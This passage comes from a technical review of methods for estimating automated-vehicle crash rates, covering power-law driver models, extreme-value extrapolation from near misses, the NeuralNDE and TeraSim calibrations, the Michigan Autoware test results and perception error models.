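The bell-curve result is strong evidence that this version produces too few crashes, because the real rate would have produced about 71. It also shows that the network's average predictions do not cause crashes on their own, although those of other driver models can. For example, *NOVA* (2026) describes a car-following formula that crashed in 44.5 per cent of simulated runs because its training target was acceleration 0.8 seconds in the future.

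The evidence for the power law is much weaker. Chen and colleagues test whether a simulated rate $\hat p$, measured over $m$ miles, differs from the real rate $p$ by computing

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}}$$

and treat a value between $-1.96$ and $1.96$ as agreement. They report $z=0.88$. Solving for $m$ gives about 1.3 million miles, which at 3.1 crashes per million miles is only about four crashes. The appendix describes a much longer distance, about 10 million kilometres for each batch of simulations. The verdict depends on which distance is right:

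| Simulated distance | Crashes | $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million miles, implied by the reported $z$ | 4 | 0.88 |
| 6.2 million miles, one batch in the appendix | 19 | 1.94 |
| 35.3 million miles, as for the bell curve | 109 | 4.6 |

The same crash rate would have failed the test at the distance used for the bell curve. Four crashes in 1.3 million miles are compatible with any true rate from about 0.9 to 8 per million miles.

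For automated cars, the power law gave 1.3 crashes per million miles, compared with real-world estimates of 0.6 to 1.0. The reported $z$ of 0.75 implies about eight crashes in 6.2 million miles. Chen and colleagues describe this rate as significantly lower than the human one, but with four human crashes and eight automated ones, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. They also report that 80 per cent of the human drivers' crashes were rear-end collisions, as in real traffic, but four or five crashes are too few to establish a percentage.

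The benchmark is a poor match for the simulation. It comes from American crash statistics, while the simulated cars drove on a German motorway, starting from scenes recorded in good weather. The simulator also counts every collision, including minor ones that drivers might not report.

### Different sites and impossible braking

Chen and colleagues call the law uniform, but its parameters vary widely between sites. The table compares the curves they fitted to acceleration along the road at two highD locations:

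| | Location 1 | Location 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2.21 | 1.51 |
| $k$ | $-0.223$ | $-0.420$ |
| Chance of exceeding 5 standard deviations | 0.50% | 3.1% |
| Chance of exceeding 10 standard deviations | 0.047% | 0.79% |
| Level exceeded once in 86 million steps | about 130 | about 3,200 |

The chance of exceeding 10 standard deviations is 17 times higher at location 2. Part of this difference may arise because the network underestimates the spread more at one site than at the other. Either way, two testers who fitted the law at different motorway sites would get very different tails.

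The last row shows how far the law extrapolates beyond the data. At motorway speed, 3.1 crashes per million miles is one crash per 86 million steps of 0.2 seconds. All of highD contains about 7.5 million steps, so it provides little evidence about deviations that rare.

The extrapolated values can be physically impossible. Even if the network predicts a standard deviation of only 0.1 m/s², 3,200 standard deviations is 320 m/s², and a car on a dry road can brake at only about 10 m/s². The description of the simulator includes no cap on acceleration. The fitted curve is also symmetric, so it makes extreme acceleration as likely as equally extreme braking.

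A simulated car that brakes at 10 m/s² for one step loses only 2 m/s. The next residual is drawn independently, so the car will probably return to normal driving straight away. Losing 20 m/s in one step would take a deceleration of 100 m/s². A real driver loses that much speed by braking hard for two seconds or more. The simulator can reproduce this only by drawing many extreme residuals in a row, so some of the simulated crashes may depend on changes in speed that no car could make. Capping the acceleration at 10 m/s² would cut off the heavy tail, and the theorem of Huang and colleagues suggests that the crash rate could fall sharply as a result.

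Residuals that persist from step to step could produce crashes without impossible jumps. *NOVA* points out that the smoothing applied to NGSIM trajectories makes the errors of any model fitted to them correlated over time. Krajewski and colleagues also smoothed the highD trajectories, so the same problem probably affects the residuals that Chen and colleagues draw independently.

How the simulated crashes happen also matters for testing an automated car. A car that leaves enough room to respond when the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s² could still hit one that stops almost instantly. If such stops caused most of its simulated crashes, its failure rate in simulation would be a poor guide to how it handles real drivers' emergency braking, even if the simulated traffic had the correct overall crash rate.

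## Estimating crash rates from near misses

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so an analyst can estimate the crash rate by recording how close each encounter came to a collision, fitting a curve to the closest encounters, and extending that curve to the point of contact. This method extrapolates the outcome of encounters, whereas a fitted driver model has to extrapolate each driver's actions into a range that nobody has recorded. If the encounters come from real roads, the method estimates the deployment failure rate without a disturbance model, but the analyst still has to assume a shape for the curve.

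### Measuring how close a crash was

Traffic researchers call a measure of closeness to a crash a *surrogate safety measure*. The most common one is time to collision, which for a car approaching the one ahead is the gap divided by the closing speed. Analysts usually grade an encounter by its lowest time to collision.

*Post-encroachment time*, which suits paths that cross, is the time between one road user leaving the area where the paths cross and the other entering it. If one car leaves that area and another enters it 0.8 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds, even if neither driver braked or noticed the other.

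Two situations with the same time to collision can differ greatly in danger. A car closing at 20 metres per second with 1 second left has to brake at 10 m/s², about the limit on a dry road. At a closing speed of 2 metres per second, 1 m/s² is enough. The *brake threat number* accounts for this difference by dividing the braking needed by the braking the car can deliver. *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) reports that measures like this one, of how close a crash is to becoming unavoidable, gave more credible crash rates than time to collision.

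The simplest way to estimate crashes from near misses is to divide the number of near misses by a fixed number of near misses per crash. But that ratio varies between studies. The 100-car study, which recorded about 250 drivers for roughly a year, collected 761 near-crashes and 82 crashes, according to Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud in *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies*. That is about nine near-crashes per crash. *Harnessing Ambient Sensing & Naturalistic Driving Systems* (2020) analyses events from SHRP2, a later American study with some 3,400 drivers. Those events include 6,881 near-crashes and 1,877 crashes, or less than four near-crashes per crash.

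### Extending the curve to contact

*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a dataset. Engineers use it with a few years of tide records to estimate how high a sea wall should be. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) states that the method assumes the process is smooth enough to extrapolate from observed levels to unobserved ones.

Let $Z$ be the severity of an encounter, defined as minus its smallest time to collision, so that a crash means $Z\ge0$. The *peaks-over-threshold* method keeps only encounters with $Z$ above a threshold $u$. For a wide range of distributions, the amount $y$ by which they exceed a high enough threshold approximately follows a *generalized Pareto distribution*:

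$$P(Z>u+y\mid Z>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets how quickly the probability falls, and the shape $\xi$ determines the form of the tail. When $\xi=0$, the formula becomes the exponential $e^{-y/\sigma}$. A positive $\xi$ gives a power-law tail, while a negative $\xi$ makes the probability zero beyond $y=\sigma/|\xi|$.

If encounters above the threshold occur $\lambda_u$ times per mile, the crash rate is

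$$\lambda_{\text{crash}}=\lambda_u\left(1+\frac{\xi\,(0-u)}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Suppose that a fleet has one encounter with a time to collision under 1 second per 1,000 miles. Then $u=-1$ and $\lambda_u=0.001$. Let the fitted scale be 0.12 seconds. The table shows the crash rate for three shapes, together with the time to collision that the closest 1 per cent of these encounters would fall below:

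| Shape $\xi$ | Crashes per mile | Miles per crash | Closest 1% of encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-0.1$ | $1.7\times10^{-11}$ | 60 billion | under 0.56 s |
| 0 | $2.4\times10^{-7}$ | 4.2 million | under 0.45 s |
| $+0.1$ | $2.3\times10^{-6}$ | 430,000 | under 0.30 s |

The highest and lowest crash rates differ by a factor of about 140,000, although the near misses differ by about a quarter of a second. If the shape parameter is below $-0.12$, the tail ends before it reaches zero seconds, so the formula gives a crash rate of zero.

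### How many near misses it takes

When the true shape is near zero, the standard error of its estimate is about $1/\sqrt k$, where $k$ is the number of encounters above the threshold. After 100,000 miles, the example fleet has 100 such encounters, so the 95 per cent interval extends about 0.2 on each side of the estimate and includes the shape in every row of the table. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on each side takes about 400 encounters.

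Even that leaves the crash rate uncertain by a factor of about 15 in either direction. Estimating it to within a factor of two at 95 per cent confidence takes about 6,000 encounters, or 6 million miles, according to the standard large-sample formula. Counting crashes instead would give the same precision after about eight crashes, or 33 million miles. In this example, using near misses reduces the driving needed by a factor of about five, provided that the generalized Pareto formula holds exactly all the way to contact. The saving grows when crashes are rarer relative to near misses, but the extrapolation is then longer and a wrong shape causes a larger error.

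The choice of threshold adds further uncertainty. A low threshold includes ordinary encounters that don't follow the formula, while a high one leaves few encounters to fit. If the formula holds above $u$, it also holds above any higher threshold $u+\delta$, with the same shape $\xi$ and scale $\sigma+\xi\delta$. Analysts therefore plot the fitted shape for many thresholds and choose one where the plot is flat. *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, 2017) says that this choice can be difficult and often depends on experience.

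Researchers have tried to select the threshold automatically rather than leave it to the analyst. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold* (2025) treats the threshold as an unknown parameter. It fits one distribution to ordinary encounters and a generalized Pareto tail to extreme ones, using data from three signalised junctions in Surrey, British Columbia. In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) weigh several criteria to select the threshold, and apply the method to brake threat numbers from Volvo's field tests. Automatic selection makes the result repeatable, but it can't establish that the formula still holds between the closest near miss and a crash.

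### Comparisons with recorded crashes

Songchitruksa and Tarko were the first to extrapolate from near misses to crashes in this way, and they tested the method at traffic lights. For *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, they filmed junctions in Indiana for eight hours each and measured post-encroachment times frame by frame, because the available software was not accurate enough. They compared the extrapolated number of right-angle collisions with police records from 1997 to 2000 and found a "promising relationship", but with a large variance. Jonasson and colleagues reproduce a chart of the results for twelve of the junctions. Its scale ends at 50 crashes in four years, and according to its notes, one forecast of 387 is not plotted. Songchitruksa and Tarko calculated that a few weeks of filming per junction would match the precision of three years of crash records.

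Extrapolating from near-crashes in the 100-car study gave far too few crashes. Of 384 near-crashes in which the instrumented car almost ran into the one ahead, only 29 had radar signals good enough to calculate the smallest time to collision. Jonasson and colleagues fitted an extreme value distribution to these 29 and predicted between 0.07 and 0.09 crashes, but there had been 14.

That interval looks much too narrow for 29 events. The fitted shape was $-0.096$, and changing it to zero would raise the prediction to 1.25. Reaching 14 would take a shape of about 0.3 with the other parameters unchanged, so sampling error alone is an unlikely explanation. A better explanation is the difference in speed that Jonasson and colleagues found. All but two of the crashes happened in stop-and-go traffic, while the usable near-crashes happened at higher speeds. In *Internal validation of near-crashes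 in naturalistic driving studies*, Jonasson and Rootzén (2014) concluded that the rear-end crashes in this study had little relevance for improving traffic safety. But a developer who wants to predict the rate of all crashes can't exclude them as easily.

Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) reached a more favourable result in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*. They were working towards validating automated cars, but their data came from 250,000 km driven by people. They called the extrapolated rate of rear-end crashes "reasonable" compared with crash statistics. At the American average, there would be about 0.3 police-reported crashes over that distance, so the test drivers' own record could not have confirmed the estimate. A second fit, using only the most extreme events, made the drivers look significantly safer than average, which the researchers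 attributed to the drivers' training. Training may have made them safer, but this result is weak evidence for that because it changes with the threshold for including events.

*Evaluating the safety of autonomous vehicle–pedestrian interactions* (Alozi and Hussein, 2022) extrapolates from recorded conflicts to estimate that automated cars have between 2.3 and 3.7 collisions with pedestrians per million kilometres. That is two to three times the rate of police-reported crashes of all kinds for American vehicles in 2013. City driving involves more pedestrians than average, but such a high figure is a reason to doubt the extrapolation before concluding that the cars are this dangerous.

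### Five junctions in Leeds

One test shows how much a crash forecast can depend on the way the near misses are fitted. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, simulated five signalised junctions in Leeds with a traffic model trained on more than 1,000 hours of driving from 19 countries. They ran the morning peak hour five times for each junction and extrapolated from the simulated near misses to crashes, either by fitting each run separately and averaging or by fitting the near misses from all five runs together. They then compared both forecasts with police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2023. The table covers four of the junctions. At the fifth, both forecasts were close to the recorded rate of one crash a year.

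| Junction | Recorded crashes per year (95% interval) | Average of separate fits | Single fit | Crashes in the simulation, scaled to a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.00 (0.21–2.92) | 1.79 | 0.01 | 0 |
| c | 0.67 (0.08–2.41) | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1,752 |
| d | 2.67 (1.15–5.25) | 4.25 | 2.11 | 47,304 |
| e | 0.33 (0.01–1.86) | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0 |

The averaged forecasts fell inside the interval at all five junctions, and the single fits at three. This is weak evidence for averaging because the intervals are wide, as the five junctions had only 17 crashes between them in three years. A forecast of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen inside all five intervals. A forecast of one crash a year at every junction would have had an average error of 0.53, slightly better than either method (0.61 and 0.56). However, someone would need crash records to know that one is a sensible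 guess, and the simulation correctly identified junction d as the most dangerous.

The two columns of forecasts use the same near misses, but at junction b they differ by a factor of about 180. At junction c, the fitted shapes ranged from $-0.42$ to $-0.04$ across the five runs. Since the crash rate rises steeply with the shape, the run with the highest shape can dominate an average, so noise in the separate fits tends to push their average up. A single fit to all the near misses from junction c has a tail that stops at a time to collision of about 0.23 seconds. This implies a crash rate of zero, although the junction had two crashes.

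The step from near misses to a yearly crash total also has problems. Liu and colleagues treat every hour of the year as if it were the morning peak. Their printed formula multiplies the crash probability of one near miss by the number of observation periods in a year, but omits the number of near misses in each period. If they used this formula for their forecasts, two junctions with identical tails would get the same forecast even if one had ten near misses an hour and the other had a thousand.

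Counting the simulator's own crashes worked much worse. The figure for junction d comes from 27 crashes in five simulated hours. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model's training data contained plenty of near misses but almost no crashes. A conventional rule-based simulator with default settings produced no crashes, and its near misses gave forecasts that were either zero or statistically invalid. Earlier researchers got usable forecasts from the same rules after adjusting them to recorded traffic at each junction.

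### Whether near misses and crashes share causes

All these methods assume that a crash is a more severe near miss, but drivers who brake late and drivers who never looked may belong to different populations. Braking late can lead to anything from a comfortable stop to a crash, while a driver who never looked does not react and so hits anything in the way.

Suppose that late braking causes $2.4\times10^{-7}$ crashes per mile, as in the example with shape 0, and that drivers who never look cause another $10^{-6}$. If those drivers escape by luck half the time, a million miles will include about one such escape and 1,000 near misses from late braking. The curve would fit the near misses very well, but the estimated crash rate would be five times too low.

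The definition of a near miss can make this worse. The 100-car study counted an event as a near-crash only if someone made a rapid evasive manoeuvre, such as braking at more than 0.5 g. It did not count events in which a driver looked at a phone, did nothing and missed the other car by luck.

Automated cars can fail in a similar way. *Extreme value analysis for safety benefit estimation of adaptive cruise control (ACC)* extrapolates from data on a line of cars on a test track and finds that a rear-end crash is extremely unlikely in normal car-following. Such data give no information about the risk of hitting a stopped vehicle that the sensors miss, because a system does not brake, even late, for an obstacle it has not detected.

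Defenders of using near misses reply that many crashes do lie on a continuum with them. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) points out that the car ahead can behave identically in both, and that a near-crash easily becomes a crash if the driver behind reacts more slowly or brakes less hard. Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) examined 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes in *A farewell to brake reaction times* and found that drivers' braking depended strongly on how urgent the situation had become. This supports the idea that crashes and near-crashes share a mechanism when drivers respond, but it is little evidence about drivers who don't respond.

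Evidence on where drivers were looking is limited. Among the near-crashes in the 100-car study, Jonasson and colleagues found no evidence that drivers who looked away for more of a three-second window had a shorter time to collision. The length of the glance that overlapped the critical moment showed some connection with time to collision, but only 25 of the events had usable video.

Analysts can reduce the problem by fitting each type of crash separately, or by using post-encroachment time, which also captures lucky escapes in which nobody braked. Neither method helps if there are too few such escapes to affect the fit. Jonasson and colleagues conclude that there is no general answer, because studies differ in how they select events, how they measure closeness and which drivers they include. Dozza, in *What is the relation between crashes from crash databases and near crashes from naturalistic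 data?*, likewise describes the relation as still unknown in cycling research.

### Near misses as starting points for simulation

In *Simulating the Unseen*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) propose *counterfactual* modelling of near misses. They would reconstruct a near miss in simulation, change what the drivers did or the conditions they faced, and find out how often it would have ended in a crash. They argue that measures such as time to collision can rank situations by severity but are unreliable for absolute risk, because many encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely. They think extreme value theory does not solve this problem, because its assumptions about the tail are strong and hard to verify.

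One way to turn this into a rate is to average over the recorded scenes. If $M$ miles of driving contain near misses that began in scenes $s_1,\dots,s_n$, their contribution to the crash rate is

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{n}P_{\hat p}(\text{crash}\mid s_i)$$

where $\hat p$ is a model of how drivers might have responded. Take a scene in which the car ahead brakes and the driver behind will crash if they take longer than 2.5 seconds to react. If reaction times follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 1 second and a spread of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, the crash probability is 0.11 per cent. If 1 per cent of drivers are also looking away for the whole time, it is 1.1 per cent, ten times as high.

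The calculation can therefore include drivers who never looked, which a curve fitted to near misses cannot do reliably. It can also combine conditions that are unremarkable on their own. Li and colleagues give the example of a slippery road, delayed braking and poor visibility, and note that simulators almost always draw such factors independently. But the calculation requires an estimate of the share of inattentive drivers. Recordings of where drivers look in ordinary traffic could provide one, if drivers look away as often in dangerous scenes as in safe ones. The calculation also leaves out scenes that almost never produce a recorded near miss, because drivers either handle them easily or crash.

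Li and colleagues also argue that learning only from crashes is statistically inefficient, and that adding near misses to which a model assigns a high crash probability would reduce the variance of the estimates. But these near misses are informative about real crashes only as far as the model is right, so a wrong model could make an estimate both more precise and more misleading. Checking the model requires detailed recordings of crashes, and Li and colleagues note that even SHRP2 captured only one or two thousand, most of them minor.

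## Adjusting a simulator until it reproduces crash statistics

Police records provide direct crash counts and cover far more driving than any collection of recorded trajectories. Developers can therefore keep a driver model fitted to ordinary traffic and change how often its drivers crash until the total matches the records. Two simulators from the University of Michigan do this. One starts with too many crashes and removes most of them, while the other starts with almost none and adds more.

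### NeuralNDE

In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) simulated a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor that has the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Roadside sensors recorded the position of every vehicle 2.5 times a second. The researchers also had trajectories, videos and police reports of real crashes there.

Their simulator, NeuralNDE, uses a neural network to predict the next movements of all vehicles from their recent ones. It reproduces ordinary driving well, but Yan and colleagues say it leads to "unrealistically high crash rates" because its training data contain so few dangerous situations.

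A filter corrects this at every time step. It first checks whether the predicted movements would lead to a conflict. If they would, the filter either accepts them, with a certain probability, or uses a second network, trained on physics and driving rules, to replace them with safe ones. The acceptance probability depends on the vehicles' trajectories, and Yan and colleagues calibrate it to crash statistics such as the crash rate and the mix of crash types.

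In about 15,000 hours of simulated traffic, NeuralNDE reportedly matched the records for crash rate, type and severity, as well as speeds, distances between vehicles, yielding behaviour and post-encroachment times.

The match in crash rate and type is a result of the calibration. In a simplified version of the filter, let $\lambda_k$ be the rate at which the uncorrected model produces crashes of type $k$, and let $R_k$ be the recorded rate. If the filter accepts a share $a_k$ of these crashes, then

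$$a_k\lambda_k=R_k\quad\text{when}\quad a_k=\frac{R_k}{\lambda_k}$$

Accepting only a fraction of the simulated crashes can match the real crash rates for any model that produces too many crashes of every type, even if its crashes look nothing like real ones. Suppose the uncorrected model produces 1,000 times as many crashes as occur in reality, and 999 of every 1,000 come from accumulated prediction errors. Accepting one crash in 1,000 at random gives the right rate, but 99.9 per cent of the accepted crashes still come from those errors.

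An acceptance probability that depends on the trajectory can favour realistic crashes. Yan and colleagues checked the realism of their simulated crashes against videos and police reports of real ones. The matches in severity and post-encroachment time are also better evidence than the match in crash rate, unless the researchers calibrated to them too.

Chen and colleagues, who proposed the shifted power law, object to a correction "spanning several orders of magnitude", apparently referring to NeuralNDE. They suggest that it may have been necessary because bell-curve models underestimate risky behaviour. That explanation does not fit NeuralNDE, whose uncorrected model produces too many crashes. Its correction is also an acceptance probability, which cannot exceed 1, so it can only remove crashes. But Chen and colleagues are right to worry about the size of a correction, because the larger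 it is, the more the crash rate reflects the filter instead of the learned driving behaviour.

### Drivers who overlook a neighbour

TeraSim, the second simulator, adds dangerous behaviour to ordinary traffic. Sun and colleagues define each addition by a trigger condition, a behaviour and a probability. For example, the trigger for a rear-end crash might be a vehicle less than 20 metres ahead that is moving at least 5 metres per second slower. The user can adjust the probabilities until the simulated crashes match real crash data.

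TeraSim supplies the traffic for the Driving Intelligence Test, the Michigan team's method for estimating an automated vehicle's crash rate. The team described the test in a 2025 paper and revised that paper into two in October 2026. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* describes the method, and Part II reports the results.

In the 2025 version, background vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model and SUMO's default lane-changing rules. Both are designed to avoid crashes, so the team had to add human error. At each time step, every vehicle has a probability $p$ of neglecting one of its six nearest neighbours for a duration $t$. A driver who neglects a car in the next lane may change lanes into it, and one who neglects a car on a roundabout may pull out in front of it. The 2025 version also lets drivers overlook traffic lights and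 signs.

Part I cites an American survey that attributes 41 per cent of crashes to recognition errors, 33 per cent to decision errors, 11 per cent to performance errors and 7 per cent to sleep and related factors. Random neglect is a natural model of recognition errors but is less suitable for decision errors. For example, a driver who misjudges a gap can brake once the danger becomes obvious, but a simulated driver who neglects a neighbour cannot respond to it until the neglect ends.

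### Fitting the error probabilities

The team calibrates the error probabilities by multiplying the base probability $p_i$ of each error type $i$ by a factor $I_i$. Let $A_{k,i}$ be the contribution of error $i$ to the frequency of crash type $k$. If the crash rate that each error causes is proportional to its probability, the simulated frequency of crash type $k$ is

$$\hat R_k=\sum_i A_{k,i}I_i$$

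The team then chooses the multipliers that minimise the total deviation from the recorded frequencies $R_k$:

$$\min_I\sum_k\big|\hat R_k-R_k\big|\qquad\text{with}\quad 0.5\le I_i\le 2$$

This is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. The limits on $I_i$ prevent large jumps.

An invented example with two errors and two crash types shows how it works. The figures are crashes per million miles:

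| | Rear-end crashes | Angle crashes |
|---|---|---|
| From neglecting the car ahead | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| From neglecting a crossing car | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Recorded total | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Multipliers of 1.26 and 2.68 would reproduce both totals, but the second exceeds the limit. The best permitted values are 1.4 and 2, which give the right number of rear-end crashes but only 0.94 angle crashes. A second round multiplies the new probabilities by 0.90 and 1.34, matching both totals.

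Part I acknowledges that the assumed proportionality holds only for small changes. Some crashes happen only when two drivers make errors at the same time, such as when one cuts in without looking and the driver behind fails to notice. Doubling both error probabilities would make such crashes four times as frequent. The team therefore reruns the simulation after each adjustment and recalculates the multipliers.

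The multipliers change only how often errors occur, not how long a driver neglects a neighbour or how well others respond.

### What the match with Michigan records proves

After calibration, the simulated drivers crashed $2.93\times10^{-6}$ times per mile, compared with $3.00\times10^{-6}$ in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types and locations was also close to that in Ann Arbor's records. Part II states that the matching crash rate confirms the simulation's fidelity.

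However, the team used the same records for calibration and validation. The 2025 version states that the team calibrated the error probabilities on Michigan crash data from 2016 to 2021, and it validates the simulated crash rate against data from the same years and the same public database. The match therefore shows that the calibration worked, but it isn't independent evidence that the simulated drivers make realistic errors. The reuse of data is harder to notice in the revision, which describes the calibration in Part I without giving the years of the data and reports the comparison in Part II.

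The target rate may also be wrong for the simulated roads. The simulation represents Mcity, the university's test track, which has an urban main road, six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. A rate for all of Michigan includes motorways and country roads. City streets with so many junctions probably have more crashes per mile. If so, the calibration made the simulated drivers too careful.

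There is less evidence that the simulation's ordinary traffic is realistic. Part II shows the distributions of traffic density, speed and waiting time at lights, but says the team had no real-world data to compare them with directly. It also calls simulating realistic human driving over long periods an unsolved problem.

### The Autoware results

The team used the calibrated traffic to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They gave it the exact positions of other road users, so perception errors could not cause crashes.

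To save time, the team used a form of importance sampling that Feng, Yan and colleagues introduced in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021). At each dangerous moment, the program identifies the background vehicle most likely to crash into the automated car. It then makes that vehicle's dangerous actions up to 3,000 times more likely and reweights the results.

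After about 3,500 laps of Mcity, the estimated crash rate was $3.01\times10^{-3}$ per mile, or one crash every 332 miles. That is about 1,000 times the human rate. At this rate, plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, so the rate could be estimated even without importance sampling.

Calibration errors are unlikely to change the conclusion that Autoware crashes far more often than human drivers. Even if its estimated rate were ten times too high, it would still crash about 100 times as often as a human. The comparison may also understate how often human drivers crash, by up to a factor of two, if the Michigan rate counts a two-car crash once but includes the miles of both cars. That would matter little for Autoware, but it could change whether a much better system appears safer than a human driver.

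The 2025 version also excludes laps in which the automated car got stuck, which could lower the estimated crash rate. One fault the test uncovered made Autoware stop partway around a roundabout, where another car might run into it.

In a separate test of fixed scenarios, Autoware passed 6 of 14 in both versions of the study, but not the same six. For example, it collided in 14 of 46 cut-in cases in the 2025 version and in none of 36 in the revision, but it went from passing the test of turning left across traffic to failing it. Changes to the software or the test cases could explain these differences. The estimated crash rate is identical in both versions, so the revision probably reuses the earlier estimate.

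In the simulated traffic, Autoware crashed several times because it kept going when it had the right of way. When another driver was about to enter a roundabout without yielding, Autoware reacted only once that driver was in its path. The estimated frequency of such crashes depends on how often simulated drivers fail to yield and how much warning they give.

### Same human crash rate, different automated crash rates

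A crash often requires one driver to make an error and another to fail to avoid the consequences. Suppose that a car encounters $e$ dangerous errors by other drivers per million miles, and that a human driver fails to avoid a crash in a share $r_H$ of them. Crash records reveal the product $e\,r_H$ but not the two factors. For an automated car that fails to avoid a crash in a share $r_A$, the crash rate is

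$$e\,r_A=(e\,r_H)\,\frac{r_A}{r_H}$$

Two different error models can both be calibrated to 3 human crashes per million miles. In the first, other drivers make 300 dangerous errors per million miles, but each gives two seconds of warning, so human drivers crash after only 1 per cent of them. In the second, other drivers make 4 dangerous errors per million miles, but each gives half a second of warning, and human drivers crash after 75 per cent of them.

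Now replace the driver who has to respond with one of two automated cars. With two seconds of warning, a cautious car fails to avoid 0.1 per cent of crashes, and a car that insists on its right of way fails to avoid 10 per cent. With half a second, both do no better than a human. The table gives the number of crashes per million miles that start with another driver's error:

| Driver who has to respond | Two seconds of warning | Half a second of warning |
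|---|---|---|
| Human | 3 | 3 |
| Cautious automated car | 0.3 | 3 |
| Automated car that insists on its right of way | 30 | 3 |

The cautious car is ten times safer than a human under the first model and no safer under the second. The other automated car is either ten times more dangerous than a human or equally safe, depending on the model. Matching the mix of crash types doesn't show which model is right, because a driver who pulls out of a side road can cause an angle crash with either amount of warning.

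The Michigan test has a similar ambiguity. Calibration adjusts only how often periods of neglect occur. Frequent short periods can produce the same crash rate as rare long ones, but the two give the automated car different chances to respond.

NeuralNDE could have a related problem, because its acceptance probabilities come from traffic in which every driver was human. If the filter applied them unchanged to an automated car that created unusual conflicts, the simulated drivers around it would avoid those conflicts as reliably as familiar ones, while real drivers might avoid them less reliably.

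Even so, calibration can remove very large errors. One of the simulated junctions in Leeds produced nearly 18,000 times as many crashes as police had recorded. In the example above, choosing the wrong error model changes an automated car's crash rate by a factor of ten, a serious but much smaller error.

### Testing on data held back from calibration

The team could calibrate the simulator on some years and test it on others. This would remove the direct circularity, but if crash rates changed little from year to year, a model that repeated the old rate would also pass.

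As a more demanding test, the team could calibrate the simulator on some junctions and then predict crashes at others from their layout and traffic, without further adjustment. These predictions should be more accurate than those made by assuming that every new junction has the average crash rate of the old ones. Detecting a 20 per cent error would take about 100 recorded crashes, or 33 million miles of traffic at the Michigan rate.

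Another option is to hold back a different kind of evidence, such as near misses. These would easily distinguish the two error models above, since the first predicts 297 dangerous errors per million miles that end without a crash and the second predicts one.

Drivers' behaviour just before a crash can also reveal an unrealistic model. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated crashes with real ones by reaction time, braking and point of impact. In the real crashes, drivers braked harder as the collision approached, but in crashes from two earlier scenario generators, the other vehicles mostly kept accelerating. A simulator could have the right crash rate and still get the drivers' behaviour wrong. The paper's own generator did better, but it is guided by reconstructed crashes from SHRP2, so its success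 is independent evidence only if it was tested on different crashes.

The most relevant test would change how one of the drivers responds, as replacing a human with an automated system does. The team could calibrate the simulator on cars without automatic emergency braking, predict the crash rate of cars that have it, and compare the prediction with crash records. A system that brakes within one second should prevent many crashes if most errors give two seconds of warning, but very few if most give half a second. The team could run the same test on complete driving systems using robotaxi fleets, if it published its predictions before seeing the fleets' crash records.

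## Models of sensor and perception error

In the Michigan test, Autoware received the exact positions of all other road users, so its estimated crash rate leaves out crashes caused by a car failing to detect something. A real automated car detects traffic with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Perception software turns their signals into a list of nearby objects, and a planner uses that list to decide how to drive.

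A simulator can generate artificial camera images and lidar readings and feed them to the real perception software. However, as Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) point out in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, most simulators can't produce sensor data realistic enough for software trained on real recordings. Many testers therefore skip the sensor data. They take the true list of objects $W$ from the simulator, add random errors $E$, and give the planner the result:

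$$\tilde W=W+E$$

Researchers call the probability distribution of $E$ a *perception error model*. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) describes such models as a way to make simulations more realistic without much computation. The errors can include missed objects, false objects, wrong classifications, and wrong positions, sizes or speeds.

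These simulations replace the perception software of the agent under test with a probability distribution, so the nominal model $\hat p$ has to describe some of the agent's software as well as the outside world.

### Fitting the errors to recordings

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) still used errors chosen by hand. In *PEM* (2023), Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues fitted them to nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Each scene lasts 20 seconds, with object positions labeled twice a second. The team replayed the raw sensor data through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and recorded its output.

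They then matched the detected objects to the labelled ones and counted a labelled object without a match as missed. The result depends on how far apart matched objects can be. They allowed up to 10 metres, so if the software places a pedestrian 8 metres from the true position, the model records a detection with a large position error. With a limit of 2 metres, the same output would count as one missed pedestrian and one false detection.

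Next, they divided the car's surroundings into 30-degree sectors and rings 10 metres wide, and sorted the objects in each cell into four levels of visibility. For each combination $c$, a Markov chain with two states determines whether the software misses an object:

$$P(\text{miss}_t\mid\text{miss}_{t-1},c)=a_c,\qquad P(\text{miss}_t\mid\text{detection}_{t-1},c)=b_c$$

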